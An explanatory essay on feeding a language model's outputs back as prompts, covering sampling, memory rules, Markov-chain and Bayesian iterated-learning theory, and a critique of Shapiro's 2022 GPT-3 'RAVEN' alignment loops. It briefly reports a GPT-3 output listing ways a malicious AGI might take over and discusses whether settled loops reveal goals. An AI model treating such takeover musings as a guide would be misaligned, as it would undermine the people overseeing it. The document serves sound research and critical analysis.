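# Feeding a language model's outputs back to it as prompts: when the outputs converge, and what that shows

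## What a self-prompting loop is and what people infer from it

In a self-prompting loop, a language model's output becomes part of its next prompt. A person writes the first prompt, and the loop then runs without new human input. Each pass from prompt to output is one step. After enough steps, the outputs of many such loops stop changing much. They repeat a sentence, stay on one topic, or give the same answer each time. This matters in practice to engineers, who use such loops to run software agents and revise drafts. Other people treat it as evidence about the model, and have concluded that the answer a loop settles on must be correct, that the answer shows what the model values, or that the model is pursuing a goal.

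### How a model turns a prompt into text

A prompt is the text that a model receives as input, such as a question, a set of instructions or an earlier conversation. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) gives a rough rate of 0.75 English words per token. The model scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would continue the text. The software around the model converts the scores into probabilities, samples one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again with the new token included. A model therefore takes its own tokens as input even within a single answer, and a self-prompting loop extends this by feeding whole answers back to the model.

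Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The token with the highest score has a 67% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. The same prompt should then give the same output every time, although tiny numerical differences in the hardware can change which token is chosen when the top scores are nearly equal.

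A model's context is all the text it can take into account at one step, and the context length is the upper limit on that text. For gpt-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model used in most of Kaplanski's experiments, the limit is 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words. The model retains nothing between calls. Earlier text influences the next output only if the operator's program puts it back into the prompt, so the designer of a loop has to decide what to carry forward.

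Developers build these models in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the prompt is "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because quizzes and worksheets contain lists of similar questions. Developers then train the base model further on examples of instructions with good responses, and usually also on people's ratings of competing responses. The resulting instruction-tuned model answers "Paris". It also has a characteristic tone and tends toward certain formats and subjects, and in a loop these tendencies affect the text at every step.

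### One loop, step by step

Suppose an operator writes a fixed text that the program puts at the top of every prompt: "A town has received a gift of money. Below is the latest plan for spending it, if there is one. Write a better plan in one sentence." The first prompt contains no plan, and the model outputs "Repair the roof of the public library." The program places that sentence under the fixed text to make the second prompt, and the model outputs "Repair the roof of the public library and open it on Sundays." The third output adds a reading room for children. By the eighth step, the outputs all give the same plan for the library and differ only in wording, such as switching between "repair" and "fix."

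Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes this procedure as aₜ₊₁ = LLM(P(aₜ)), where aₜ is the output at step t and P is the template that wraps it in the fixed text. The notation shows that P is applied at every step, which a casual description of the model "running by itself" leaves out. Although the operator acted only once, the request for a better plan has entered the prompt eight times by the eighth step.

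The memory rule determines what goes into P. In the town example, each new plan replaces the last one in the prompt; this is the replace rule. Konwinski (2023) published an extreme case, a program in which even the instructions are part of the replaceable text. In his prompt, which begins "You are a recursive function", he lists a few variables and asks the model to repeat the paragraph with the variables updated to the next Fibonacci number (each is the sum of the two before it). The program feeds each output back as long as it starts with those opening words, so the instructions stay in the prompt only if the model copies them. When Konwinski ran the program at temperature 0, the model was still copying the instructions at the sixteenth output, but it gave the number as 2504 instead of 2584.

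Under the append rule, the program keeps all the earlier text and adds each new output at the end. In the town example, the eighth prompt would contain seven earlier plans, nearly all of them about a library. The prompt grows until it reaches the context length or a lower limit set by the designer. Kaplanski, for instance, kept only the most recent 12,000 characters in one set of runs and the full history in another.

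A summary rule carries forward a shorter record instead of the outputs themselves. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes an agent that worked on cosmology software for a few days and kept a progress file as its memory. He recommends that such a file record failed approaches as well as finished tasks, because otherwise later sessions repeat the failures. Finally, in a two-sided dialogue, each participant receives the other's output as a message. One side might propose plans for the town while the other answers as a member of the council. When both sides are copies of one model, the loop is a self-conversation.

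The scaffold is everything in the loop except the model: the fixed text, the memory rule, the turn format, the length limits and the stopping rule. Stopping rules are easy to overlook, but they limit what an observer can claim. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents that run on without end, lists the usual bounds as maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits, and treats them as protection against runaway costs. If a program halts after ten steps, nobody knows whether the town's plan would have moved on to a swimming pool at step fifty.

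A self-prompting loop changes only the prompt, whereas training a model on its own outputs changes the model. Self-prompting loops also differ from looped language models, which *Solve the Loop* (2026) discusses. Those models repeatedly apply one block of the network to an internal numerical state before producing any text.

### What people use the loops for

Repeated revision is the use closest to the town example. Tacheny cites Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises its own output and then rewrites it. Each cycle takes three calls to the model, one to draft, one to criticise and one to revise, each with its own template. The revision then starts the next cycle.

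Agents are the most common commercial use of self-prompting loops. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, that repeatedly chooses an action and takes in the result. The loop can run without human input, but the tool results bring in outside information, which the town loop never gets. For example, Mishra-Sharma's agent could compare its numbers with those of an established program that does the same calculation, and it was told to aim for agreement within 0.1%.

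Some consumer products now run such agents unattended for long periods. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, along with Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, all of which keep working after the user has left. An executive at the advertising group S4 Capital spoke of coding agents that run for 36 to 48 hours, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. Most sessions are much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's coding agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds between human contributions, and only the longest 0.1% of these stretches passed 45 minutes. Those figures date from the beginning of the year and cover interactive sessions, where a person is usually close by.

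Running time is also a poor guide to the number of steps. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that an always-on agent is asleep most of the time. When an event wakes it, it completes a task, saves a record and goes back to sleep. Prakash's *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) describes an agent that orders stock and waits two days for a manager's approval, then three weeks for the goods. An agent that "ran for a month" may therefore have taken only a few dozen steps, with plenty of new information arriving between them.

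Researchers also build loops to find out what a model does when left alone. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from four companies three times each, for ten cycles a run. The fixed text included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each model received its full history and could store notes in a database. A human operator replied only when the model sent a message. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns: in seven, the model produced projects, such as a new search algorithm modelled on ant colonies; in four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour; and in seven, it wrote philosophically about its own nature.

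### Three readings of a settled loop

Since at least a 2022 experiment on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, people have drawn conclusions from loops that settle. They have drawn more from self-conversations that end on a recurring theme. The town example illustrates their reasoning.

One conclusion is that the library is the best use of the money. The reasoning is that each step was a chance to find a fault in the plan, so a plan that survives many rounds of revision has passed many checks. This reasoning is sound for some procedures. To find the square root of 2, start from any positive number x, replace it with the average of x and 2/x, and repeat. The numbers settle at 1.41421…, and they can settle nowhere else, because the root is the only positive number that the rule leaves unchanged. The reasoning holds for the library only if a model told to write a better plan leaves only good plans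 unchanged, and it may also leave unchanged plans that are merely familiar and well phrased. Kaplanski cautions that his measure of stability does not measure factual accuracy, since a false claim can be stable too. Someone who trusts the settled answer can reply that models do catch some of their own mistakes and that repeated review should catch more of them than a single pass, though how often this happens has to be tested.

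People also draw conclusions about a model's values. They argue that nobody mentioned libraries, so the preference for them must have come from the model, much as a free afternoon shows what a person cares about. Szeider's results give this some support. All three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and all three of its o3 produced projects, while all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 went to philosophy. The low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2, make similar runs more likely, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because xAI's Grok 4 ran at temperature 0 and fell into a different pattern each time. The differences between models therefore need explaining, but it is less clear that "values" is the right word for them. Szeider thinks that training data and architecture probably account for the patterns. His fixed text also did more than give the model freedom, since it described the model as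 an agent "designed for continuous exploration". If a value is a preference that would also guide the model's choices elsewhere, then the library has to turn up under other fixed texts and in other kinds of task, which one settled loop cannot show.

The boldest conclusion people draw is that the model is pursuing a goal. Suppose the operator inserts a sentence at step nine saying that the library has burned down, and by step twelve the plan is to build a new one. People attribute goals to each other and to animals when they return to the same end by a different route, and it seems arbitrary to refuse the same inference here. The variety of routes matters more than the return itself, because a planner finds new means when the old ones fail. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, but it has only one way back, and nobody supposes that it has a goal.

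Even flexible persistence may come from the scaffold. Mishra-Sharma recommends what programmers call the Ralph loop, which sends an agent back to work whenever it reports that it has finished, with a prompt asking whether it is really done. Someone who saw only the outputs would think the agent was remarkably determined. Gaps in memory can give much the same impression. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent that chose its own tasks sometimes failed to record that it had completed one, and set itself the same task again in the next run. Someone who attributes the persistence to a goal can accept both cases and still hold that some loops would keep returning to the library after the operator had removed every such cause. To test that, the operator has to vary the fixed text and the memory rule while keeping the model the same.

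## Six GPT-3 loops and the conclusion drawn from them

In 2022, David Shapiro, who makes YouTube videos about building software with language models, ran six self-prompting loops on GPT-3 about an imaginary AI called RAVEN. He described them on OpenAI's developer forum in a post titled *AGI Alignment Experiments*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical AI that could do almost any mental work a person can, and alignment is the effort to make such a system act as people intend. Shapiro wanted to know which purposes would keep an AGI's thinking steady over a long run, and used GPT-3 as a stand-in for one. He concluded that instruction-tuned models settle quickly and harmlessly, and that one set of goals he had devised keeps even a base model steady.

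The evidence that Shapiro wrote the post is indirect but consistent. Class Central's *AGI Alignment Experiments*, an entry in a catalogue of online courses, lists the companion video under his channel, and a reply on the forum greets the author as "Dave". On the same forum, *Coming Soon* (daveshapautomator, 2021) announced *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture*, a book that Shapiro calls his own in his videos. The models discussed in a follow-up comment suggest a date between February and November 2022. In it, the author compares OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with a tuned version of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model released that February, and OpenAI released a successor to text-davinci-002 in November. Shapiro also made a video on that comparison, according to Class Central's *Alignment Research*.

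### Two models, three purposes, twenty steps

Shapiro ran each loop on one of two versions of GPT-3, a base model (which he calls the foundation model) and an instruction-tuned model (INSTRUCT). OpenAI offered both at the time. Fortune (2022) reported in January that OpenAI's testers much preferred the tuned version, although it did slightly worse on some academic benchmarks, and that customers could still choose the original.

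The fixed text was what Shapiro calls an agent model, a few sentences in which RAVEN introduces itself. All three versions contain the line "I am an AGI with global presence and I can do anything", but they differ in the purpose that follows. One gives RAVEN the three goals that Shapiro had proposed under the name Core Objective Functions: to reduce suffering for all living things, to increase prosperity for all living things, and to increase understanding among intelligent beings. Another gives it a single goal, to "maximize the future freedom of action for humans", taken from the scientist Alex Wissner-Gross. The third has "no hard goals" and leaves RAVEN free to do as it likes.

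At each step, the program first summarised everything generated so far. It then gave the model a prompt made of the agent model, the summary and the line "The following are my thoughts:", which the model continued. The program cut each output off at 256 tokens, or about 190 words, to limit repetition. Pairing each of two models with each of three agent models gave six runs, which together took more than 800 calls to GPT-3. Six runs of 20 steps need only 120 calls to produce the "thoughts", so unless Shapiro repeated some steps, about 85% of the calls were used to write summaries.

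### The base model's runs

With the three goals, the base model began in RAVEN's voice: "I will use my abilities to prevent all suffering." By step 7 the text had shifted from what RAVEN would do to whether an AGI would care, and it repeated that such a system "may be indifferent to suffering". At step 11 the model listed ways a malicious AGI might take over, though one item was that a bad AGI might turn good. At step 17 it argued for and against building AGI at all. The last output proposed changes to RAVEN's goals, including that "the third primary goal should not mention prosperity at all", and then repeated one sentence about understanding until it ended.

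The freedom-of-action run changed genre as well as subject. The step 1 output describes a technology for altering human genes, with a warning about overpopulation and a proposal for a machine to prevent the technology's use, and then repeats the prompt. Step 7 is a scene from a play in which RAVEN holds out its hand to a character called R-0037. Step 11 lists the benefits and dangers of nanotechnology, and step 17 is a reader's review that begins "I enjoyed this book". Step 20 contains notes on a simple AGI project, followed by an account of a novel in which a machine called RAVEN must stop the gene technology from step 1.

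The model was given no goal and made one up, writing that its programmers had told it to revive Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Step 7 contains "I am the best" and then "I am an AGI" repeated many times. Step 11 repeats a sentence praising newsgroups, and step 17 is a boast that loops: "My processing power is immense. My memory is eternal." Step 20 is a hostile review ("The author is arrogant and it shows in the story") of a story, apparently the one that the earlier steps had produced.

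Such jumps are understandable because a base model continues a document. A summary full of talking machines looks like the plot of a science fiction novel, and on the internet a review often follows a plot summary.

### The tuned model's runs

The instruction-tuned model's outputs were shorter, tidier and much more alike. In the three-goal run, step 1 is a list of five principles that begins "All life is valuable and deserving of protection". A principle about the value of life also comes first at steps 7, 11, 17 and 20. The list shrank to four items, its wording changed a little, and step 11 expanded each item into a paragraph. Even so, the outputs of steps 1 and 20 are largely interchangeable.

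The freedom-of-action run started with the argument that people will have more freedom if they can adapt, that adapting takes better information, that better information takes better predictions, and that better predictions take more data, which RAVEN needs its "global presence" to connect. Step 7 was about giving people information on future trends. At step 11 the model turned to the meaning of life and the nature of reality. By step 17 it was back to data and prediction, and the last output was an explanation of machine learning.

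Without a goal, the tuned model opened with ten lines of self-praise, such as "I have no limits or boundaries" and "I am very confident and always believe in myself". By step 7 its output also included a wish to make "a positive impact on the world". The remaining samples contained both themes, with more about helping others and less about RAVEN's own powers.

### What Shapiro concluded

Shapiro calls the base model "intrinsically stable" when given his own three goals and says that it did not "go off the rails". He calls its freedom-of-action run intrinsically unstable and compares its behaviour without a goal to "grandiose narcissism in humans". In his view, all three tuned runs converged within a few cycles. He writes that the tuned model without a goal "decided that it wanted to contribute to society", and he calls this a stable goal.

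Shapiro thought stability had drawbacks as well as benefits. The tuned model became repetitive, and he worried that an autonomous machine's tendency to "get stuck in a rut" could do harm. He suggested that base models, which he found more creative and philosophical, might suit long open-ended tasks better. He also said of the tuned runs that "The agent model dictated which conclusion it came to". If that is right, the settled text partly repeats what Shapiro wrote, so it can't be read simply as evidence about the language model.

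### How far the outputs bear this out

The post does not define or measure stability. Shapiro judged the outputs by reading them, knowing which model had written each one and which agent model was his own. This matters most for the base model's three-goal run, the only one of its three runs that he calls stable. The last output of that run gets stuck repeating a sentence, but so does the no-goal run at steps 11 and 17, and he calls the no-goal run unstable. The three-goal run stays on the subject of AGI and its purposes, but it does not hold a position on them, and it ends by proposing to drop one of the goals meant to keep it stable.

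His summary of the base model's runs is also inconsistent. He writes that only his own agent model "produced stable results", but two paragraphs later he writes that "regardless of which agent model was used, there was no convergence". Both statements could be true if "stable" means staying on topic and "convergence" means producing nearly the same output at each step. But by that definition the freedom-of-action run was also somewhat stable, since at step 20 it returned to gene technology, its topic at step 1.

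Shapiro reports only one run for each combination of model and agent model, so the strength of the evidence from the six runs depends on which of these readings we choose. Suppose the type of model made no difference and chance alone decided which runs settled. If exactly three of the six settled, the probability that they would be the three tuned runs is 5%, because only one of the 20 ways to pick three runs from six picks all the tuned ones. If the base model's three-goal run also counts as settled, the probability that the four settled runs would include all three tuned runs is 20%, or 3 of the 15 possible sets. The evidence that his own goals made a difference is weaker still. If one of the three base-model runs was going to stay on topic whatever its purpose, the chance that it would be the one with his goals is a third. All these figures assume that his labels are correct.

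The outputs do not follow the agent model closely enough to say that it "dictated" the result, though the claim is plausible because the program put the purpose back into the prompt at all 20 steps. In the tuned three-goal run, the word "prosperity" was in every prompt but is in none of the five published outputs. The output at step 20 also omits suffering and understanding, and is closer to the American Declaration of Independence ("life, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness") than to Shapiro's goals. In the tuned freedom-of-action run, the outputs do not mention human freedom after step 7. The model had moved from that goal to prediction as a means of achieving it, and then to a means of achieving prediction, so a reader could not have guessed RAVEN's purpose from the last output alone.

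The outputs follow step 1 closely. The three-goal run kept its opening list. At step 17 of the freedom-of-action run, the model wrote about underlying causes and about connecting "all available data", both of which come from its first output. The summaries must have carried these phrases forward, because nothing else connected step 17 to step 1. A summary keeps the main points and drops the asides and doubts, so repeated summarising favours short general statements, and the tuned model produced plenty of these from the start. Some of the convergence may therefore come from the summaries rather than from the model's "thinking". The post does not say which model wrote them. If the tuned model summarised for both, it also influenced the base model's runs.

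One run can't separate these influences, but Shapiro could have done so by running the same agent model several times. If the tuned three-goal runs had all ended on life, liberty and dignity, the agent model and the training would be the likely causes. The result would instead be an accident of step 1, preserved by the summaries, if each run had kept whatever list it started with.

The two models' outputs also differed in format and in how they ended, which affects how settled a text looks. Thirteen of the fifteen tuned outputs in the post are numbered lists, compared with one of the base model's. Lists of different principles look alike, whereas a play and a book review look unrelated even when both are about RAVEN. The length limit cut off ten of the base model's fifteen outputs in mid-sentence, but only one of the tuned model's. The tuned model usually stopped after finishing a list, while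 the base model usually kept going until it reached the limit, so it had more room to wander or get stuck.

Shapiro's description of the base model as narcissistic has a similar problem. The tuned model had the same agent model and was just as boastful at step 1, but he judged its run "generally benign or benevolent". RAVEN's introduction includes a claim to be able to do anything, which encourages either model to boast.

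The most interesting change in the experiment came after step 1 of that tuned run. Neither the agent model nor the first output mentions helping anyone, but by step 7 the model was writing about its positive impact on the world, and it was still doing so at step 20. The summaries can preserve an idea once it appears, but they do not explain why this idea appeared rather than another. Training is a plausible cause, since OpenAI's reviewers had rewarded the tuned model for being helpful, and comparing base and tuned models over many more runs can test that. One run cannot show that the theme would appear again. It also does not show that the model had adopted a goal, since RAVEN never had to choose between helping people and anything else.

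Shapiro proposed using multiple agents and simulated worlds in his next experiments, and a reader on the forum suggested letting the agents talk to each other between steps. Either change would have added possible causes for the results, which already had too many. A simpler experiment would have been more useful, with many runs of each combination, a measure of similarity chosen in advance, and a set of runs in which the program removed RAVEN's introduction after step 1.

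## What mathematics predicts about repeated prompting

Almost any procedure that repeatedly takes its own output as input will settle in some sense, whether or not it involves reasoning. The settling of Shapiro's loops, which he treated as a finding about GPT-3, may therefore reveal little about the model. Where a loop settles, how fast, and whether the final answer still depends on the original question can be informative, and simple mathematics helps to separate these properties from the settling itself.

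### Loops without randomness

A loop at temperature 0 with the replace rule and a limit on the length of each output always ends in a cycle, which may be a fixed point (a cycle of length one). The last output is the only part of the prompt that changes, so it determines the next prompt, and at temperature 0 that prompt determines the next output. Only finitely many texts fit under the limit, so the loop must eventually produce a text that it has produced before. From then on, it repeats everything that followed that text the first time.

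The argument works for any model, so the existence of a cycle is no evidence about the model. How soon the cycle begins is more informative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and Shapiro's limit of 256 tokens, there are about 10¹²⁰³ possible outputs, and the argument guarantees a repeat only within that many steps. Even a machine that assigned every text a successor at random would take more than 10⁶⁰¹ steps on average to repeat itself. If a language model's loop repeats within 20 steps, the model must be turning a great many different prompts into the same few outputs. The sooner the loop repeats, the more strongly the model merges different texts. The repeated outputs show what it merges them into, such as a correct answer or a cliché.

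Konwinski's Fibonacci program produced sixteen outputs without repeating itself, because the task required a new number each time. But Fibonacci numbers keep getting longer, so if output length is limited, even a perfect model would eventually have to repeat itself or stop.

### Loops with random sampling

Above temperature 0, the same prompt can lead to different outputs, so a loop can move to a different text even after an output has repeated its prompt. Under the replace rule, the probabilities for the next output depend only on the last output. A process with this property is a Markov chain, and the conditions it moves between are its states. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives the standard results for chains with finitely many states, and its formulas for two states are enough to show the main effects.

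Suppose that a loop always writes about topic A or topic B. From A it switches to B with probability 0.1, and from B it switches to A with probability 0.3. The probability that it is writing about A then changes as follows:

| Step | Loop started on A | Loop started on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 48% |
| 3 | 80% | 59% |
| 5 | 77% | 69% |
| 10 | 75% | 75% |

In the long run, the loop must switch from A to B as often as it switches back. If a is the probability of leaving A and b the probability of leaving B, this happens when A's share of the time is b / (a + b), which here is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. The shares of 75% and 25% are the chain's stationary distribution, because probabilities that reach these values stop changing. The difference between the two columns shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b, or 0.6, at every step. After ten steps it is less than one percentage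 point, so the starting topic has almost no influence.

In this example, the probability of each topic settles, but each run keeps switching topics. Someone watching a short run could easily miss this, because a loop that is on A has a 35% chance of staying there for the next ten steps and might seem to have settled on A for good.

Now suppose the operator adds a sentence to the fixed text, and the probabilities of leaving become 0.02 for A and 0.5 for B. The share of A rises to 0.5 / 0.52, or 96%, and a loop on A has a 67% chance of staying there for 20 steps. The model hasn't changed, so the stationary distribution depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a single sentence in the prompt may cause a strong pull toward A.

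If a and b are both 0, the loop stays on the topic it started with. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a state that a chain can enter but never leave. Here both topics are sinks, so the start decides the outcome. If a and b are both 1, the loop alternates between the topics forever, like the two-step cycles of some loops that rewrite a text. The same chain can describe self-correction if "right" and "wrong" replace the two topics.

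The two-topic chain is only an approximation, because what comes next depends on a text's wording as well as its topic. A text about A that mentions B in its last sentence, for example, is probably more likely to lead to B. The theory applies exactly when each state is a whole text. The sampling formula gives every token a probability above zero, so any output can in principle follow any prompt, and the loop has exactly one stationary distribution. No text is a true fixed point, but some can look like one. If a model copies each token of a 40-token sentence with probability 0.999, it copies the whole sentence 96% of the time and stays on it for about 25 steps on average. Many programs exclude unlikely tokens from the draw, which can turn such a sentence into a real sink.

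### When the loop keeps its history

Under the append rule, the next output depends on all the earlier ones, and different runs can settle on different mixes of outputs. Suppose that the prompt starts with one text on each of two topics, A and B, and that the model picks its next topic in proportion to the texts already there. If it first picks A, the probability of A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if it picks A again, to 3/4. This process is called Pólya's urn. The share of A settles in every run, but at a different value each time, and with this start every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In one run out of five, A ends up with more than 80% of the outputs, although the model has no built-in bias toward A.

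Real models do not follow this rule exactly, but it shows why the memory rule matters when interpreting a settled loop. The starting point's influence fades in the two-topic chain, while the urn preserves and amplifies the influence of its first few outputs.

A context limit makes the loop a Markov chain again. Once the window is full, the program drops the oldest text to make room for the new, and the probabilities for what comes next depend only on the window's current contents. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves this for n-gram models, which choose each token based on only the last few. It shows that the chain has one stationary distribution if it can get from every context to every other and has no fixed period. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves a similar result for language models that generate text beyond their context limit, and finds that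 models with longer contexts need more steps to reach the stationary distribution. These results have little practical value for a model with a context of 128,000 tokens, since a loop of short outputs may end long before the window fills.

### Chains of learners

Mathematicians can say exactly where one family of loops ends up. The result comes from research on iterated learning, a model of how languages change in which a learner hears sentences from an earlier learner, infers the language behind them, and produces new sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish worked out what happens when every learner follows Bayes' rule and starts from the same assumptions.

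A Bayesian learner has a prior, P(h), which is the probability of each hypothesis h before any data arrive. After seeing data d, the learner moves to the posterior:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d | h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The learner then samples from the posterior, choosing each hypothesis with its posterior probability, and uses the chosen hypothesis to generate data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of a learner choosing a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw, provided that the chain can move between all the hypotheses.

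For example, suppose each learner sees ten coin tosses, estimates the probability of heads, and simulates ten new tosses for the next learner. The learners share a Beta(8,2) prior, which has a mean of 0.8 and carries as much weight as ten tosses, eight of them heads. After seeing k heads, a learner's estimate is (8 + k) / 20 on average. If the previous estimate was θ, then k is 10θ on average, so the next estimate averages 0.4 + 0.5θ. Starting from 0.2, the expected estimates are 0.5, 0.65, 0.725 and so on, approaching 0.8. Estimates in individual runs vary around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 in the long run.

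The chain converges to 0.8 even if the real coin lands heads only 20% of the time. Nobody tosses the real coin after the first round, so later learners get no new evidence about it, while the prior influences every inference. More tosses per round slow the drift but don't change where it ends. With 90 tosses, the gap to 0.8 shrinks by 10% a round instead of 50%. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a similar effect in models trained on their own output, where passing on 50,000 passages per generation slowed the growth of their biases but did not stop it.

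The proof starts with a learner whose hypotheses already follow the prior. The data from that learner have the overall probability P(d), so the next learner chooses h with probability Σ P(h | d) P(d), summed over all possible data. By the rules of probability, this sum is P(h), so the next learner's hypotheses also follow the prior.

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. Griffiths and Kalish analyse this case with two languages. Suppose that the prior gives the first language a probability of 60%, that half of all situations do not distinguish the languages, and that speakers make errors 5% of the time. By their formulas, learners who sample end up speaking the first language 60% of the time, while learners who choose the most probable language end up speaking it about 95% of the time. The second figure would be the same for any prior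 between 50% and 95%. A weak initial bias can therefore produce a strong final preference, and the size of that preference is a poor guide to the strength of the bias.

### Using the chain to read a model's assumptions

If language models behave like learners who sample, a loop can reveal their priors. Zhu and Griffiths tried this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1. In one task, the prompt gave a man's current age and asked how long he would live. The program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. The most common final predictions matched those from human experiments for lifespans and five other everyday quantities. People tend to overestimate the reigns of pharaohs, and GPT-4's answers were more accurate than theirs.

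Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether a prior from the loop could predict GPT-4's answers outside it. They asked GPT-4 to judge how strongly a protein affected a gene, and compared its judgements with those of a Bayesian model. For proteins that switched genes on, the correlation was 0.86 when the Bayesian model used the prior from the loop, and 0.85 when it used a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switched genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the prior from the loop gave a slightly larger average error. The loop therefore captured some of GPT-4's assumptions, but it improved the predictions only a little.

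The coin task produced an odder result. After 12 rounds, most of GPT-4's estimates were close to 0 or 1, as if its prior favored coins that nearly always land on the same side. Zhu and Griffiths point out that experiments on people have found the same pattern. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation that doesn't require a prior. If the model just repeats the proportion it sees, answering 70 out of 100 after seeing seven heads in ten tosses, the number of heads in each simulated set of ten changes by chance until it reaches zero or ten, and then stays there. More than half of the runs that start with five heads reach one of these extremes within 12 rounds.

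Cui and Yu varied the starting number of heads to tell the two explanations apart. A model that samples from a posterior should reach the same distribution from any start, whereas a model that repeats proportions should end on all heads more often when it starts with more heads. The results for gpt-4o-mini closely matched the prediction for repeating proportions. Two Claude models ended near 0.5 from every start. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 itself, so its result remains ambiguous.

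Their test cannot confirm that a model is sampling from a prior. In the coin task, gpt-4o ended near 1 from every start, but Cui and Yu attribute this to the model never predicting zero heads, which leaves all heads as the only outcome where the chain can get stuck. One of Zhu and Griffiths's forecasts has a similar weakness. The prompt gave a year for the arrival of human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow, and the program drew the year for the next prompt at random between 2024 and the answer. The median answer settled at 2042. But a model that always added nine and a half years to the year in the prompt would also settle at a median of 2042, from any starting year. Such a model would assume a gap between the two events but no date for either, and the 2042 would come largely from the experimenters' choice of 2024 as the lower limit.

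### When the loop exaggerates a bias

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) assume instead that models act like learners who choose the most probable hypothesis. They prove that a chain of such learners ends on a single hypothesis, which is at least a local peak of the prior. They count the prompt's instructions as part of the prior, so in their account the instructions help determine where the chain ends.

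They tested this with puzzles about which objects turn on a light. At each step, a model read some examples, stated a rule and wrote new examples for the next step. To create a bias, they named one object "screen" and added a sentence to the instructions that had nothing to do with the rule: "Turn off the screen after the experiment." The original examples left open whether the screen turned on the light, but the models in these loops tended to conclude that it did not. When the examples gave only weak evidence, the models became almost certain of this at five of the six levels of bias that the experimenters tried.

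In another experiment, a model repeatedly wrote new acronyms after seeing its previous ones. Ren and colleagues expected it to prefer acronyms that are also common words. About 94% of the final acronyms were common words when four of the 20 starting ones were, and 44% were when only two of the starting ones were. The bias grew in both cases, but the result still depended on the starting acronyms at the end of the experiment. The bias grew much less when a filter passed on only acronyms that were not common words.

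These results are better evidence for the general claim that loops strengthen biases than for the exact theory. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's assumptions do not hold for every language model system. Their mathematics assumes that the model chooses the most probable hypothesis, while Zhu and Griffiths assume that it samples one. Cui and Yu found that this behaviour varies between models, and between tasks for the same model. The town loop does not fit either theory well, because its fixed text is a request for a better plan rather than for an inference from data.

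### Detailed balance

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, propose a more general law. A chain has detailed balance if, in the long run, it moves from any state f to any state g as often as it moves from g to f. If π is the stationary distribution, the condition is

π(f) P(g | f) = π(g) P(f | g)

Any chain with two states satisfies detailed balance, but a chain with three may not. Suppose that a loop moves from topic A to B, from B to C and from C to A with probability 0.3 each, and in the opposite directions with probability 0.1 each. It spends a third of its time on each topic, yet it keeps circulating in one direction. Detailed balance rules out this circulation. It also lets us give each state a number, called its potential, such that a move to a state with lower potential is more likely than the move back.

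To test the condition, Song and colleagues gave models a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and asked for another such word. In 20,000 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13. Gemini ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline". Motivational speakers have long used both words to illustrate this sum, so the models' training data probably included them as ready-made answers. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 words, which allowed a better test. Under detailed balance, the product of the probabilities around any loop of three words should be the same in both directions. The two products matched, within the margin of error, for 140 sets of three words.

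That margin was wide. The model made about 31 attempts per word, so many of the probabilities rest on one or two occurrences. The test also covers only sets in which the model moved between every pair of words, so it leaves out many one-way moves, which are the most likely to break the condition. In a second experiment, an agent searched for formulas to fit data. The potentials that Song and colleagues estimated matched the observed moves with a correlation of 0.92, but they were estimated from those same moves, so this is weaker evidence than a match on new data would be. The paper's supplement also describes an agent for which the condition need not hold.

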